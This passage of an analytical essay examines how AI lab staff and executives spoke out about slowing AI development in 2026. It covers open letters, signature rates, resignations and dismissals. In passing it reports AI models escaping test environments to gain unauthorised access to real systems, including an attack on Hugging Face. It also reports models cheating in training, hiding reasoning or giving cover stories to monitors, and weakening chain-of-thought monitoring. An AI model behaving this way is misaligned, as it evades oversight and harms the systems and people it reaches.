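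| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for international tools to pace AI development | 1,134 at launch, 1,324 by August 2 | Anthropic 9.8%, OpenAI 3.3%, Google 1.9% | Anthropic's chief executive signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

The shares for 2026 are rough, because outsiders have to estimate how many people each lab employs.

### Seven hundred names, then thirteen

Nearly everyone at OpenAI signed the letter of November 2023, but it is poor evidence of how many wanted Altman back. Microsoft had offered jobs to anyone who left, so threatening to resign was fairly safe. Employees were also about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale might have fallen through without him. Business Insider later reported that long-serving staff with valuable equity had drafted the letter and that some colleagues felt pressured to sign. Once 700 people had signed,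 only about 70 had not. An employee who agreed with the board could still have signed to protect the share sale or to avoid standing out.

Even the signature of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, is hard to interpret. He had voted as a board member to remove Altman, and three days later he signed the letter demanding Altman's return. He said he regretted his part in the board's actions. He may have changed his mind about Altman, or seen that the company was about to collapse.

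Seven months after that letter, only 13 people signed "A Right to Warn". Platformer reported that 11 were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. The signers wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk. All four signers still at OpenAI were anonymous, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either lab to give his name.

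The OpenAI staff who signed the November 2023 letter were protecting their shares and siding with most of their managers, whereas "A Right to Warn" criticised the people who could fire them. It also concerned the fear of speaking out, so the employees with most reason to sign were probably the most afraid to. The gap in signatures between the two letters therefore doesn't mean that staff had become 100 times less willing to sign.

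### Letting rivals' staff know where you stand

"We Will Not Be Divided" openly set out to create common knowledge, with the stated purpose of creating "shared understanding and solidarity". The Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, and was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. According to the letter, quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. The signatories argued that this tactic would fail once people at each company knew their rivals' position.

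This response makes sense if each company would refuse as long as it expected the others to. Suppose Google would lose three times as much by refusing alone as it would gain if everyone refused. Acemoglu and Jackson's formula implies that its executives should refuse only if they are at least 75% sure that OpenAI will too. An official who casts doubt on OpenAI's resolve could therefore change Google's decision without offering Google anything.

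The public list let staff at Google and OpenAI see how many people objected and know that staff at the rival company could see it too, which private messages between friends could not have done. About half of the signatories withheld their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, but the organisers had checked that all of them were current employees. The number of objectors could therefore become common knowledge even though many of their identities did not. The organisers did not work for any AI company, so no lab could punish them for going first.

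However, the letter showed executives what staff at rival companies wanted, which is weaker evidence of what those companies' executives would do. TechRadar wrote that while the letter was still gathering signatures, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

Leaders and staff seem to have influenced each other in this case. The Decoder reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had already voiced support for Anthropic's position when more than 100 Google AI staff wrote to him separately, asking the company to adopt the same limits. His remarks probably made the letter safer to sign, and the letter put pressure on him to turn his remarks into company policy.

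The order of events at OpenAI is less clear. Altman told employees on Friday, February 27, that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. The blogger Reece (2026) quoted the letter that day, so it was public by then. Altman may have been responding to it, or he may have been planning his memo anyway.

An early count in The Decoder listed nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google. By February 28, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) listed 93 and 573, so OpenAI's total had roughly doubled while Google's had more than tripled. OpenAI staff may have felt less need to sign once Altman had apparently agreed with them. If so, a leader's endorsement can reduce the number of signatures. But the difference may also reflect Google's far larger workforce and its history of protest. In 2018, thousands of its workers objected to Project Maven,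 which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire.

### More than a thousand names

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about AI systems that do AI research and so speed up their own development. They wrote that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

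A copy of the list saved on launch day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by August 2, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Other signatories included the chief scientists of Meta's AI division and of Thinking Machines, a smaller lab, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and head of AI safety. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, were not among the named signatories.

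Anthropic and OpenAI had both officially endorsed the letter by late that evening, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The public response at Meta was more mixed. On the same day, Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Still, 62 Meta employees had signed at launch, 51 of them by name, so some lab staff will evidently sign a letter like this without a lead from their chief executive.

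### Why Anthropic's rate was highest

Andrew Trask, an AI researcher quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, roughly estimated signature rates that evening by searching the letter's website for each employer's name and dividing the number of results by its LinkedIn staff count. The anonymous shares below come from akrolsmir's slightly earlier copy.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Rate | Anonymous share | Chief executive named on the list? |
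|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 24% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 18% | No |
| Google / DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 35% | No |

I expect a chief executive's signature to reassure some people, but these figures can't show how many, so we can't conclude that Amodei's signature tripled the rate at Anthropic.

The gap between the companies is probably real, even though LinkedIn staff counts can include contractors and former employees and miss anyone without a profile. OpenAI's 350 signatures would match Anthropic's rate only if OpenAI had about 3,600 employees, a third of the LinkedIn figure. Google's 1.9% is more doubtful because the staff figure looks like an estimate for Google DeepMind, while the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as its cloud business. The rate would be lower if it counted only DeepMind's signatories or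 used all of Google's staff.

Differences in who joins each company could explain the whole gap in signing rates between Anthropic and OpenAI. If 20% of worried employees signed at each company, 49% of Anthropic's staff and 17% of OpenAI's would have been worried. If half the staff at each company were worried, about 20% of those employees signed at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The signature counts fit both cases equally well, but Amodei's influence could have contributed to the gap only in the second.

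Some of the signatures support the first explanation. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 complaining about its priorities, signed as an Anthropic employee. So did William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two former OpenAI employees who had signed "A Right to Warn". All three counted toward Anthropic's total and could no longer count toward OpenAI's. They had also criticised the industry publicly before Amodei signed a letter like this with them, so they hardly needed his permission.

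OpenAI's leaders did not discourage anyone from signing, either. Two of its most senior researchers signed, the company endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. The two companies' leaders therefore differed fairly little, so leadership alone is unlikely to have tripled the signing rate. A Google researcher pointed out in her comment on the letter that Hassabis had also supported the ability to slow down, yet Google's rate was the lowest of the three.

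At Anthropic, 24% of signatories withheld their names, compared with 18% at OpenAI. This is only weak evidence against the idea that Amodei's example made signing feel safe. A reassuring leader might draw in nervous people who would otherwise not have signed, and some signatories may have been hiding from hostile strangers online, whom no chief executive controls.

The organisers' contacts could matter as much as any leader's signature. Rooprai reported for Reuters that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), a hostile investigation in *The Stanford Review*, traced links between these groups and effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. If the organisers began with friends who shared their concerns, they would probably have reached more people at Anthropic.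 But Wang's evidence is mostly past jobs, donations and forum accounts, which cannot show who asked whom to sign. One of Guidelight's leaders, Steven Adler, used to work at OpenAI and presumably knew many people there. OpenAI had also subpoenaed Encode the year before, which might have made some OpenAI employees wary.

The letter's wording may also have widened the gap. On June 4, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic staff who signed in July were therefore supporting something close to company policy. A letter criticising Anthropic might have produced a very different ranking.

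The military letter suggests that a company's signature rate is not a stable measure of how outspoken its staff are. In February about six Google employees signed for every one at OpenAI, but in July OpenAI had far more signatories than Google. Neither workforce is likely to have changed that much in five months, so each letter's subject and the people who circulated it must have made a large difference.

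### Who signed first

Amodei's staff may have followed him if he signed early and they saw his name, or they may have influenced him if he signed after hundreds of them. The public list doesn't show who signed first, because it puts prominent people at the top and gives no signing times.

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were circulating the letter internally before its launch, and it had also reached Google DeepMind, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by 杨 in *OpenAI、Anthropic员工联署呼吁美国“控制AI发展速度”*. It was not yet clear how many people would sign.

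About 86% of the names on the August 2 list were already there at launch, so most signatories decided before the public could see who else had signed and before the two companies issued their endorsements. Trask's count was slightly higher than akrolsmir's, by 20 names at OpenAI, 13 at Anthropic and eight at Google. OpenAI gained the most names after its endorsement, but 20 are too few to show that the endorsement had any effect. Some people may have signed because they heard about the letter in the news.

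Collecting names privately also changes the problem that Granovetter described. Someone who posts a warning on X is alone until others join her, but if a letter's organisers wait to publish until they have enough names, even the first signatory appears in public alongside everyone else. People who would never speak out first can therefore still sign early. Any cascade would have happened out of sight, as people heard from colleagues or organisers that others were signing.

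Even a full record of signing times would not show everything leaders did. Anthropic's staff had known the company's position for nearly eight weeks. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier in July, giving leaders and staff a common reason for alarm. Altman's role is also unclear. Axios reported in July that he had told reporters OpenAI helped shape the letter's language, but in August it reported that he had credited the company's researchers. If researchers negotiated the text on their own, the company's endorsement looks more like a response to pressure from staff, but if executives approved the text first, staff were signing something their bosses had already made acceptable.

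### Strong wording or many names

Nate Soares of MIRI, who in 2025 had urged lab staff to speak more bluntly, was glad the letter existed but thought it was "softpedaling". In comments that thezvi reproduces, he went through it clause by clause. The letter began by saying that AI could help create a much better future but that this was not guaranteed. Soares compared this to engineers praising the commutes a new bridge would allow while disagreeing about whether it would collapse. He thought a phrase about addressing "emerging risks" let the public think of hacking incidents while the signatories thought of human extinction. He also objected to the emphasis on security and oversight, which he expected to be useless against AI that was rapidly improving itself.

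Soares accepted that getting people to sign usually requires phrases such as "may need". But since the letter already contained that hedge, he thought the rest of the sentence could be bolder. He would have said that society may need the option to *stop* before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, preferred Soares's sentence but defended the organisers' choice, because "stop" would have lost them many signatures. He thought nobody could have made the letter stronger without losing signatories. He also thought it was deliberately vague, so that people could sign whether they feared extinction or only wanted a contingency plan, and whether they thought the time to slow down was now, later or perhaps never. Soares had seen the reference to "work already underway" as an attempt to pretend that things were under control, but Mowshowitz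 read it as a pitch to the White House.

Nanda is one of the people the milder wording won over. In 2025 he had declined to call publicly for a ban, and had said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees could be persuaded to call for one. In July he signed the letter by name and called it "obviously good" to have the option of slowing down. The 1,134 signatures do not prove his earlier estimate wrong, because it was about a ban, which is a much stronger demand.

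The letter's wording was broad enough for people who disagreed widely to sign it. An Anthropic employee who signed did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and a Google researcher warned that pacing could do more harm than good if handled badly. One OpenAI employee called his own endorsement "conflicted". Another thought the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development, and an Anthropic manager described building AI smarter than humans without international controls as "insane and suicidal". Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

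Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees would sign a letter asking the government to prepare for a slowdown. Of those, 100 would also sign one asking for a slowdown now, and 20 of those 100 would sign one asking every lab to stop. An official who mistakes the first letter for a call to slow down now will overestimate support for that threefold. If she sees only the last letter, she may think almost nobody is worried. The organisers could have avoided both mistakes by letting each person tick the strongest of several statements they agreed with, though some people might then have refused to sign beside colleagues who wanted a ban. The comments gave some of this information, but only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left one.

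The choice between more signatures and stronger wording also depends on who is supposed to act. One reader of thezvi's post doubted that the letter would achieve much, because the 2023 OpenAI letter had put pressure on the signatories' own bosses, whereas this one aimed to change government policy. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that officials know they lack expertise and that credible public signals help them justify acting. Such an official could probably justify action more easily with a mild request signed by several chief scientists than with a blunt one signed by 20 unknown engineers.

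Lab staff themselves may need a blunter letter. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A Google engineer hoped for more, writing that coordination would become possible once people in every lab, and in China and the US, saw that the others also thought they needed to slow down. They could not learn that from the letter, because people who opposed slowing down had signed it too.

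## September to December 2026: who spoke first

Six weeks after the July letter, several lab employees said under their own names how worried they were. The order matters because a later statement cannot have prompted an earlier one.

| Date in 2026 (Pacific time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 3 | OpenAI releases a new model, GPT-6 Astra |
| September 6, by 3:14 pm | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, publishes an essay in favour of slowing down |
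| September 8, about 4:46 pm | The Wall Street Journal publishes a story quoting Jacob Coxon |
| September 8, about 5:04 pm | Coxon announces on X that he has resigned from Anthropic |
| September 8, about 11:18 pm | Samuel Marks, a team leader at Anthropic, backs him |
| September 9, by 12:33 am | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has also backed him |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei and Sam Altman call for slower development |
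| September 13 | Amodei says he mostly agrees with Coxon |
| October 1 | OpenAI fires three employees |
| November 24 | Axios reports that staff fear their companies' unreleased models |
| November 25 | Axios reports a dispute over handing decisions to AI |

The times for Coxon and Marks come from the ID numbers of their X posts, which encode when each was posted. A time marked "by" is when The Next Web published a story about the statement, which was made earlier. Nolan dated Coxon's resignation to Monday, September 7, but the ID of Coxon's post and other news reports indicate Tuesday.

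### OpenAI's leaders, then Coxon

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed. Part of his evidence came from tests at OpenAI, which monitors its models largely by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. The tests showed that this monitoring was becoming less reliable, partly because the models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

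OpenAI published the essay on its own website, so staff could assume that quoting it was safe, but they could also find support in it for carrying on. Pachocki wrote that the company was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on the same day, OpenAI said its AI agents did 3.1 days of work for each day worked by a human. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) put the two announcements in one headline.

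Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also warned, a few days before Coxon resigned, that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in a personal essay that people could lose control of AI if nobody acted. Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, asked shortly before Coxon's announcement whether things were moving too fast.

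Clark probably didn't prompt Coxon. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, notes that the Wall Street Journal's story came out 18 minutes before Coxon's thread, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon must have talked to the newspaper beforehand, so he had probably made up his mind before that afternoon. Pachocki's essay, two days earlier, could have influenced him, but nothing he is known to have said suggests that it did.

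Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, rather than on safety. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had spent only four months at Anthropic and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, and his warning was more likely to lower their value than raise it. That makes it hard to see the resignation as marketing for either company. However, he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

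Coxon was therefore mainly describing what people at the labs believed and predicting what they would do. Colleagues could confirm the description by stating their own beliefs, without revealing secrets.

### The replies

Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to have one. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported this reply within seven and a half hours of Coxon's first post.

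Marks wrote that Coxon's thread was well worth reading and that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down", but said he was not speaking for Anthropic. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Two safety staff at OpenAI posted that they also thought the labs should slow down. Curi wrote that "several" colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed Coxon's concerns, which suggests that Coxon had only a handful of named supporters.

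paddo also lists Pachocki among those who confirmed Coxon's account, quoting his remark that this was a time for "extreme caution". But that remark was already in the essay Pachocki had published two days before Coxon resigned. Someone who read only the list would think that Coxon had drawn out OpenAI's chief scientist.

The companies said little at first. Anthropic gave CBS a standard statement about its safeguards, and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Hubinger and Marks backed Coxon four days before Amodei called for a slowdown and five days before he said he agreed with Coxon. They couldn't have known exactly how Amodei would react, but they knew he had signed the July letter, which Marks cited in his own post, and had been calling for regulation for months.

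By September 13, Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's 2024 complaint about OpenAI had about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026, which came with a similar warning, had 1 million. paddo thinks the replies made the difference, because colleagues had stayed silent after earlier resignations. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the resignation.

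Another reason, Lichtenberg suggests, is that the public had turned against the industry in the meantime. Polls in February and March 2026 were the first to show a majority opposing data centres, and by September at least 71% opposed having one built nearby. Luck may also have helped, since how far a post spreads can depend on whether a few large accounts share it early. Testing paddo's explanation would require knowing how fast the post was spreading before Hubinger replied, which the final view count doesn't show. The view count is an even worse measure of how many people agreed, and fewer than one view in 200 led to a like.

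Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, meaning that people revealed views they already held once others had done so. Lichtenberg suggests a less flattering explanation, an availability cascade, which is Kuran and Sunstein's term for a belief coming to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A true belief can spread this way as easily as a false one. Each description could fit different people. Hubinger was stating his own long-considered estimate, while someone who had never thought about AI might have come to fear it that week because so many people were talking about it.

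There is some evidence that the researchers' fears were not new. In a 2022 survey cited by Nolan, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of advances in AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate was not much higher. It was startling mainly because of where he worked and because he gave it in public, in support of a colleague who had just accused their employer of recklessness.

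### The chief executives

On the morning of Saturday, September 12, NPR ran a story about worried researchers, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026). By the afternoon, NPR had changed the headline to *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) and described Amodei and Altman as "the latest to urge caution". NPR also reported in the headline that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public.

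Amodei made his call in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He and Coxon agreed more about the danger than about what to do. Coxon had suggested the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also thought no private company should be starting the final stretch towards superintelligence, but under Amodei's plan Anthropic would still choose its own pace, with outside evaluators watching.

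paddo concludes that agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is a little unfair to Amodei. Four days earlier, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the country couldn't pause because China wouldn't, so Amodei was contradicting a government that could make trouble for his company. But his agreement does seem to have changed little about what he was proposing. For staff, it probably mattered more as a promise of tolerance. Anyone at Anthropic who had wondered whether Hubinger would get into trouble now had a fairly clear answer.

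### Do executives soften what they say?

Coxon claims that executives tone down in the press the fears they express in private. If this is true, it would be evidence of preference falsification by the people in charge. Lab executives have few bosses to fear, so the pressure would have to come from investors, customers, officials and one another.

Softer language in an interview isn't always falsification. An executive who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe might say "serious risks" to a reporter and "I'm terrified" to a friend, and mean both. He might also choose calm words because he expects people to dismiss alarming ones. Kuran's theory applies if he held back something more alarming because he expected disapproval. Coxon's phrase, that executives want "to sound sensible", could describe either motive.

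Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at the labs are frightened, which is only half of Coxon's claim. Confirming the other half would require comparing what the same executive said in private and in public at about the same time. The closest available evidence is gossip. A commentator called Trazzi claimed to have seen private messages about two unnamed lab chief executives, and Astral Codex Ten discussed the claim in July in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. The blog's author guessed that the claim was true and that the two were Amodei and Demis Hassabis, both of whom had hinted that they might favour something like a pause. He admitted that Trazzi had given no evidence, and gave a 25% chance that one of the two was Altman.

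Pachocki's essay includes a more direct recollection. In mid-2023, after the first promising results from a new way of training models to reason, he and a colleague spent a night at the office taking in the "sobering fact" that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. They wondered how to alert others. So by his own account, he felt this was serious three years before he published the essay. But he wrote it after such fears had become respectable, so he may have exaggerated his earlier concern, as Kuran would expect.

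Coxon's claim is the opposite of a suspicion Axios also reported, that labs exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, made a different complaint in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He said technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the reverse, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat plans for compulsory outside audits in several states. His complaint is compatible with Coxon's claim, because an executive could be terrified in private and moderately worried in public, and still pay people to fight a law that would slow his company down. People who judged him only by his lobbying would then underestimate his fear even more than those who judged him by his interviews.

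Share sales may soon provide a better comparison. A company that sells shares to the public must describe the risks to its business in a prospectus, and Nolan notes that these might include existential ones. Executives who leave out a danger they privately expect could face lawsuits, so they have less reason to sound sensible. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so a mention of human extinction would prove little. A much more detailed description of the danger than the same executives had given in interviews would be stronger evidence.

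### Are senior staff more worried?

If Marks is right that concern rises with rank, a junior researcher who keeps quiet for fear of seeming hysterical has misjudged her bosses, and they could best correct this by saying what they think. If Coxon's claim is also right, the people with the most to say, and the least to lose by saying it, chose their words most carefully.

The pattern may arise because senior staff see more evidence, such as results from unreleased models. They may also have joined early because they were already worried, especially at Anthropic. Or the pattern may not exist, because Marks can only observe concern that people express to him.

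Suppose that half of senior staff and half of junior staff are worried. If 80% of the worried senior staff admit it to Marks but only 40% of the worried junior staff do, he will hear concern from 40% of senior colleagues and 20% of junior ones. He would honestly conclude that senior staff are more worried, when they are just freer to say so. In that case the preference falsification would be among junior staff, the reverse of what Coxon described.

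The pattern may also differ between companies. Coxon thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes, while people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" them. If Anthropic's senior staff are unusually worried, Marks may be right about his own employer and wrong about the industry. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) reports that some employees told Axios in November that executives had grown out of touch with the risks. Those employees might not have known what executives say in private, or they might have known and been unimpressed because the executives kept building. The employees may also have meant business executives, while Marks had senior researchers in mind.

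An anonymous survey of staff would test Marks's claim if it covered their rank, their estimate of the danger, and what they think the ranks above and below them believe. If junior staff greatly underestimated how much danger their bosses see, a leader could change a great deal by being frank. If they guessed about right, something other than mistaken beliefs about their bosses must be keeping them quiet.

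### The October dismissals

Once the chief executives called for a slowdown, staff could ask what the executives planned to do about it. The Financial Times reported rifts over how to put the calls into practice. Then, on October 1, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak and two other safety researchers.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information and breaking the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe, but they dispute this. Curi read the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only so much dissent. If the company was punishing dissent, other outspoken employees would probably suffer even when they had been careful with information, whereas if it was enforcing a rule, it should also have fired people who broke the rule but had never criticised anyone. Outsiders cannot make either comparison because companies rarely announce whom they have dismissed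 or why.

OpenAI clearly did not punish everyone who wanted to slow down, since it had published Pachocki's essay itself. But its treatment of a chief scientist is a poor guide to how it might treat a less senior researcher, who could be put off posting without being sure of the company's motives. Suppose she would lose $2 million in shares if OpenAI fired her, and had thought that posting carried a 1% risk of that. After October 1, she thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI fired the three for speaking out, in which case she puts her own risk at 7% rather than 1%. Her overall estimate rises to 4%, and the expected cost of posting rises from $20,000 to $80,000, even though she thinks OpenAI may well be telling the truth.

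Two days later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had left the company. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, Robinson argued that labs should operate like nuclear plants. Magazines usually need more than two days to prepare an essay, so he probably didn't write it in response to the dismissals. The essay also doesn't show that the dismissals had failed to frighten anyone, since he had resigned and OpenAI could no longer fire him.

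### November

According to Parekh's summary of Axios' November 24 report, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable models. Some wanted to restrict those models to internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. They said the models cheated to score well in training, and sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

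OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic also pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. Neither company told its staff they were wrong to worry, which would have been difficult after September.

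The critics in September gave their names, but most of those in November were anonymous. The October dismissals may have made people more cautious, but the subject had also changed. Hubinger had only said what he believed, whereas an employee who describes how an unreleased model behaves is disclosing confidential information and might have wanted anonymity at any time. If fear had grown, there should also have been fewer signed posts giving general opinions about risk after October 1 than before, but nobody seems to have counted them.

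A day later, leaders and staff also appeared to disagree about whether humanity should hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios' *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

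Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He opposed AI governing society, which he distinguished from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei had made it safer in September for his staff to say that AI might kill everyone, but in November he may have made it less safe for them to say that AI should one day be in charge. An employee who holds the second view now knows that her chief executive finds it absurd, at least when others attribute it to him, and that rivals will use it against the company. If surveys later find that hardly anyone at Anthropic holds this view, the result may partly reflect preference falsification.

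Former employees kept addressing the people who had stayed. Coxon had asked lab researchers whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Shaya Zarkesh later wrote a letter to former colleagues at Anthropic. Former employees have nothing more to lose at the company, so it is easier for them to write such appeals than for current employees to answer them.

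### Did leaders go first?

Senior people at OpenAI spoke before Coxon, and the founders of the company he resigned from had already signed a letter about slowing down, so in that sense leaders had opened the way. In June, Amodei had written that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation", and that governments should require testing of the most advanced models as they do for aeroplanes. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic had also raised the possibility of slowing down if the whole world did so together. gentic.news pointed out that neither had proposed a treaty, a way to check compliance or an event that would trigger the slowdown, so the offer committed them to nothing.

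It's less clear whether these statements caused anyone to speak. The replies at Anthropic began within hours of Coxon's thread and referred to it directly, so the thread clearly prompted them. Coxon was a junior employee who had just left, and those who answered him included two leaders of research teams. If people had been waiting for permission from above, Pachocki's essay should have produced a similar rush of support from named staff at OpenAI on September 6 and 7, and there is no report of one. But the essay may still have made staff readier to speak when something more dramatic happened two days later.

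### Did staff push the chief executives?

Curi argued on October 2 that "a small cadre of elite AI researchers" was challenging executives and shaping policy, and that some of them had become nearly as influential in the debate as Altman and Amodei. Her evidence was OpenAI's support for two state bills, Greg Brockman's cancelled donation, and Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon, which researchers had complicated.

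In early September, Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned, and Amodei then mentioned him by name. The timing fits this thesis, but Amodei had been moving in that direction since June at the latest, and Altman had already issued warnings. Several chief executives also spoke in the same news cycle, which must have taken some arranging. If they began arranging it before September 8, Coxon can at most have affected the timing and tone. Dated drafts of Amodei's essay, or the companies' first messages about it, would settle the matter.

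OpenAI might have delayed selling shares anyway, though the delay looks like a more expensive concession. Nolan had reported on September 9 that the timetable was already slipping towards the following year, so Altman may have been giving a better reason for it.

The case for pressure from below is stronger on legislation, where the company changed course after researchers openly criticised what it was doing. But sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted to a political backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents, and that they had decided some regulation was coming and wanted to shape it. Executives with those motives would back an auditing bill at the last minute whether or not their staff complained.

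### Were both reacting to the same events?

OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to PBS. Both companies paused some testing. Pachocki and Marks each mentioned these incidents in September, and Amodei discussed the attack on Hugging Face near the start of his essay. Because a chief scientist, a team leader and a chief executive at two rival companies all gave the same reason, it is probably a large part of the explanation.

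The incidents don't explain the timing so well. They happened in July, and the July letter followed quickly, but most of the statements considered here came about six weeks later. More recent events could explain the delay. In the days around Coxon's resignation, OpenAI released Astra, said it had built an "automated research intern" and announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Nolan reports that it had also begun training an even more powerful model on August 28. Staff would have known about some of this before the public did, so they and their leaders could have become alarmed together without either persuading the other.

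If the events themselves prompted people to speak, people at labs whose leaders had said little should also have spoken. The supporters of Coxon whom journalists named worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose models had escaped and whose leaders had been most vocal, so their support can't be used to separate the effect of the events from the effect of the leaders. Staff at Meta would make a better comparison, because they heard about the same incidents while Mark Zuckerberg was arguing for giving everyone access to superintelligence. A count of their public statements in the week after September 8 would show how much they said without encouragement from their leader.

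### How much does scarcity protect?

If Amodei and Altman acted out of fear of losing scarce researchers, they should have given the most to those who were hardest to replace and might leave. Coxon had already left, so he had no work to withhold. He could have influenced his former employer only by embarrassing it or by encouraging others to leave too, and no report mentions a wave of threatened resignations before September 12.

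Scarce skills may better explain who could speak safely. Pachocki helped invent the methods OpenAI's models depend on, and the company would be very reluctant to lose him. The researchers Curi describes as having enormous leverage are those who make models more capable. The three people OpenAI fired in October worked on safety, and whatever the company's reason, their skills did not protect them.

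## How funders and donors affect what others say

Some lab researchers can disagree with their bosses more safely because their skills are scarce. People who work on AI risk at nonprofits and universities rarely have that protection, because many depend on grants and funders reject most of the projects they see. Executives' political donations and investors' decisions about which companies to back can also affect what people say.

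### When one funder supplies most of the money

A funder can lead a grantee to say less without asking her to. She doesn't know exactly what would make her lose the next grant, so she has to guess, and she will guess cautiously if she has few other places to apply.

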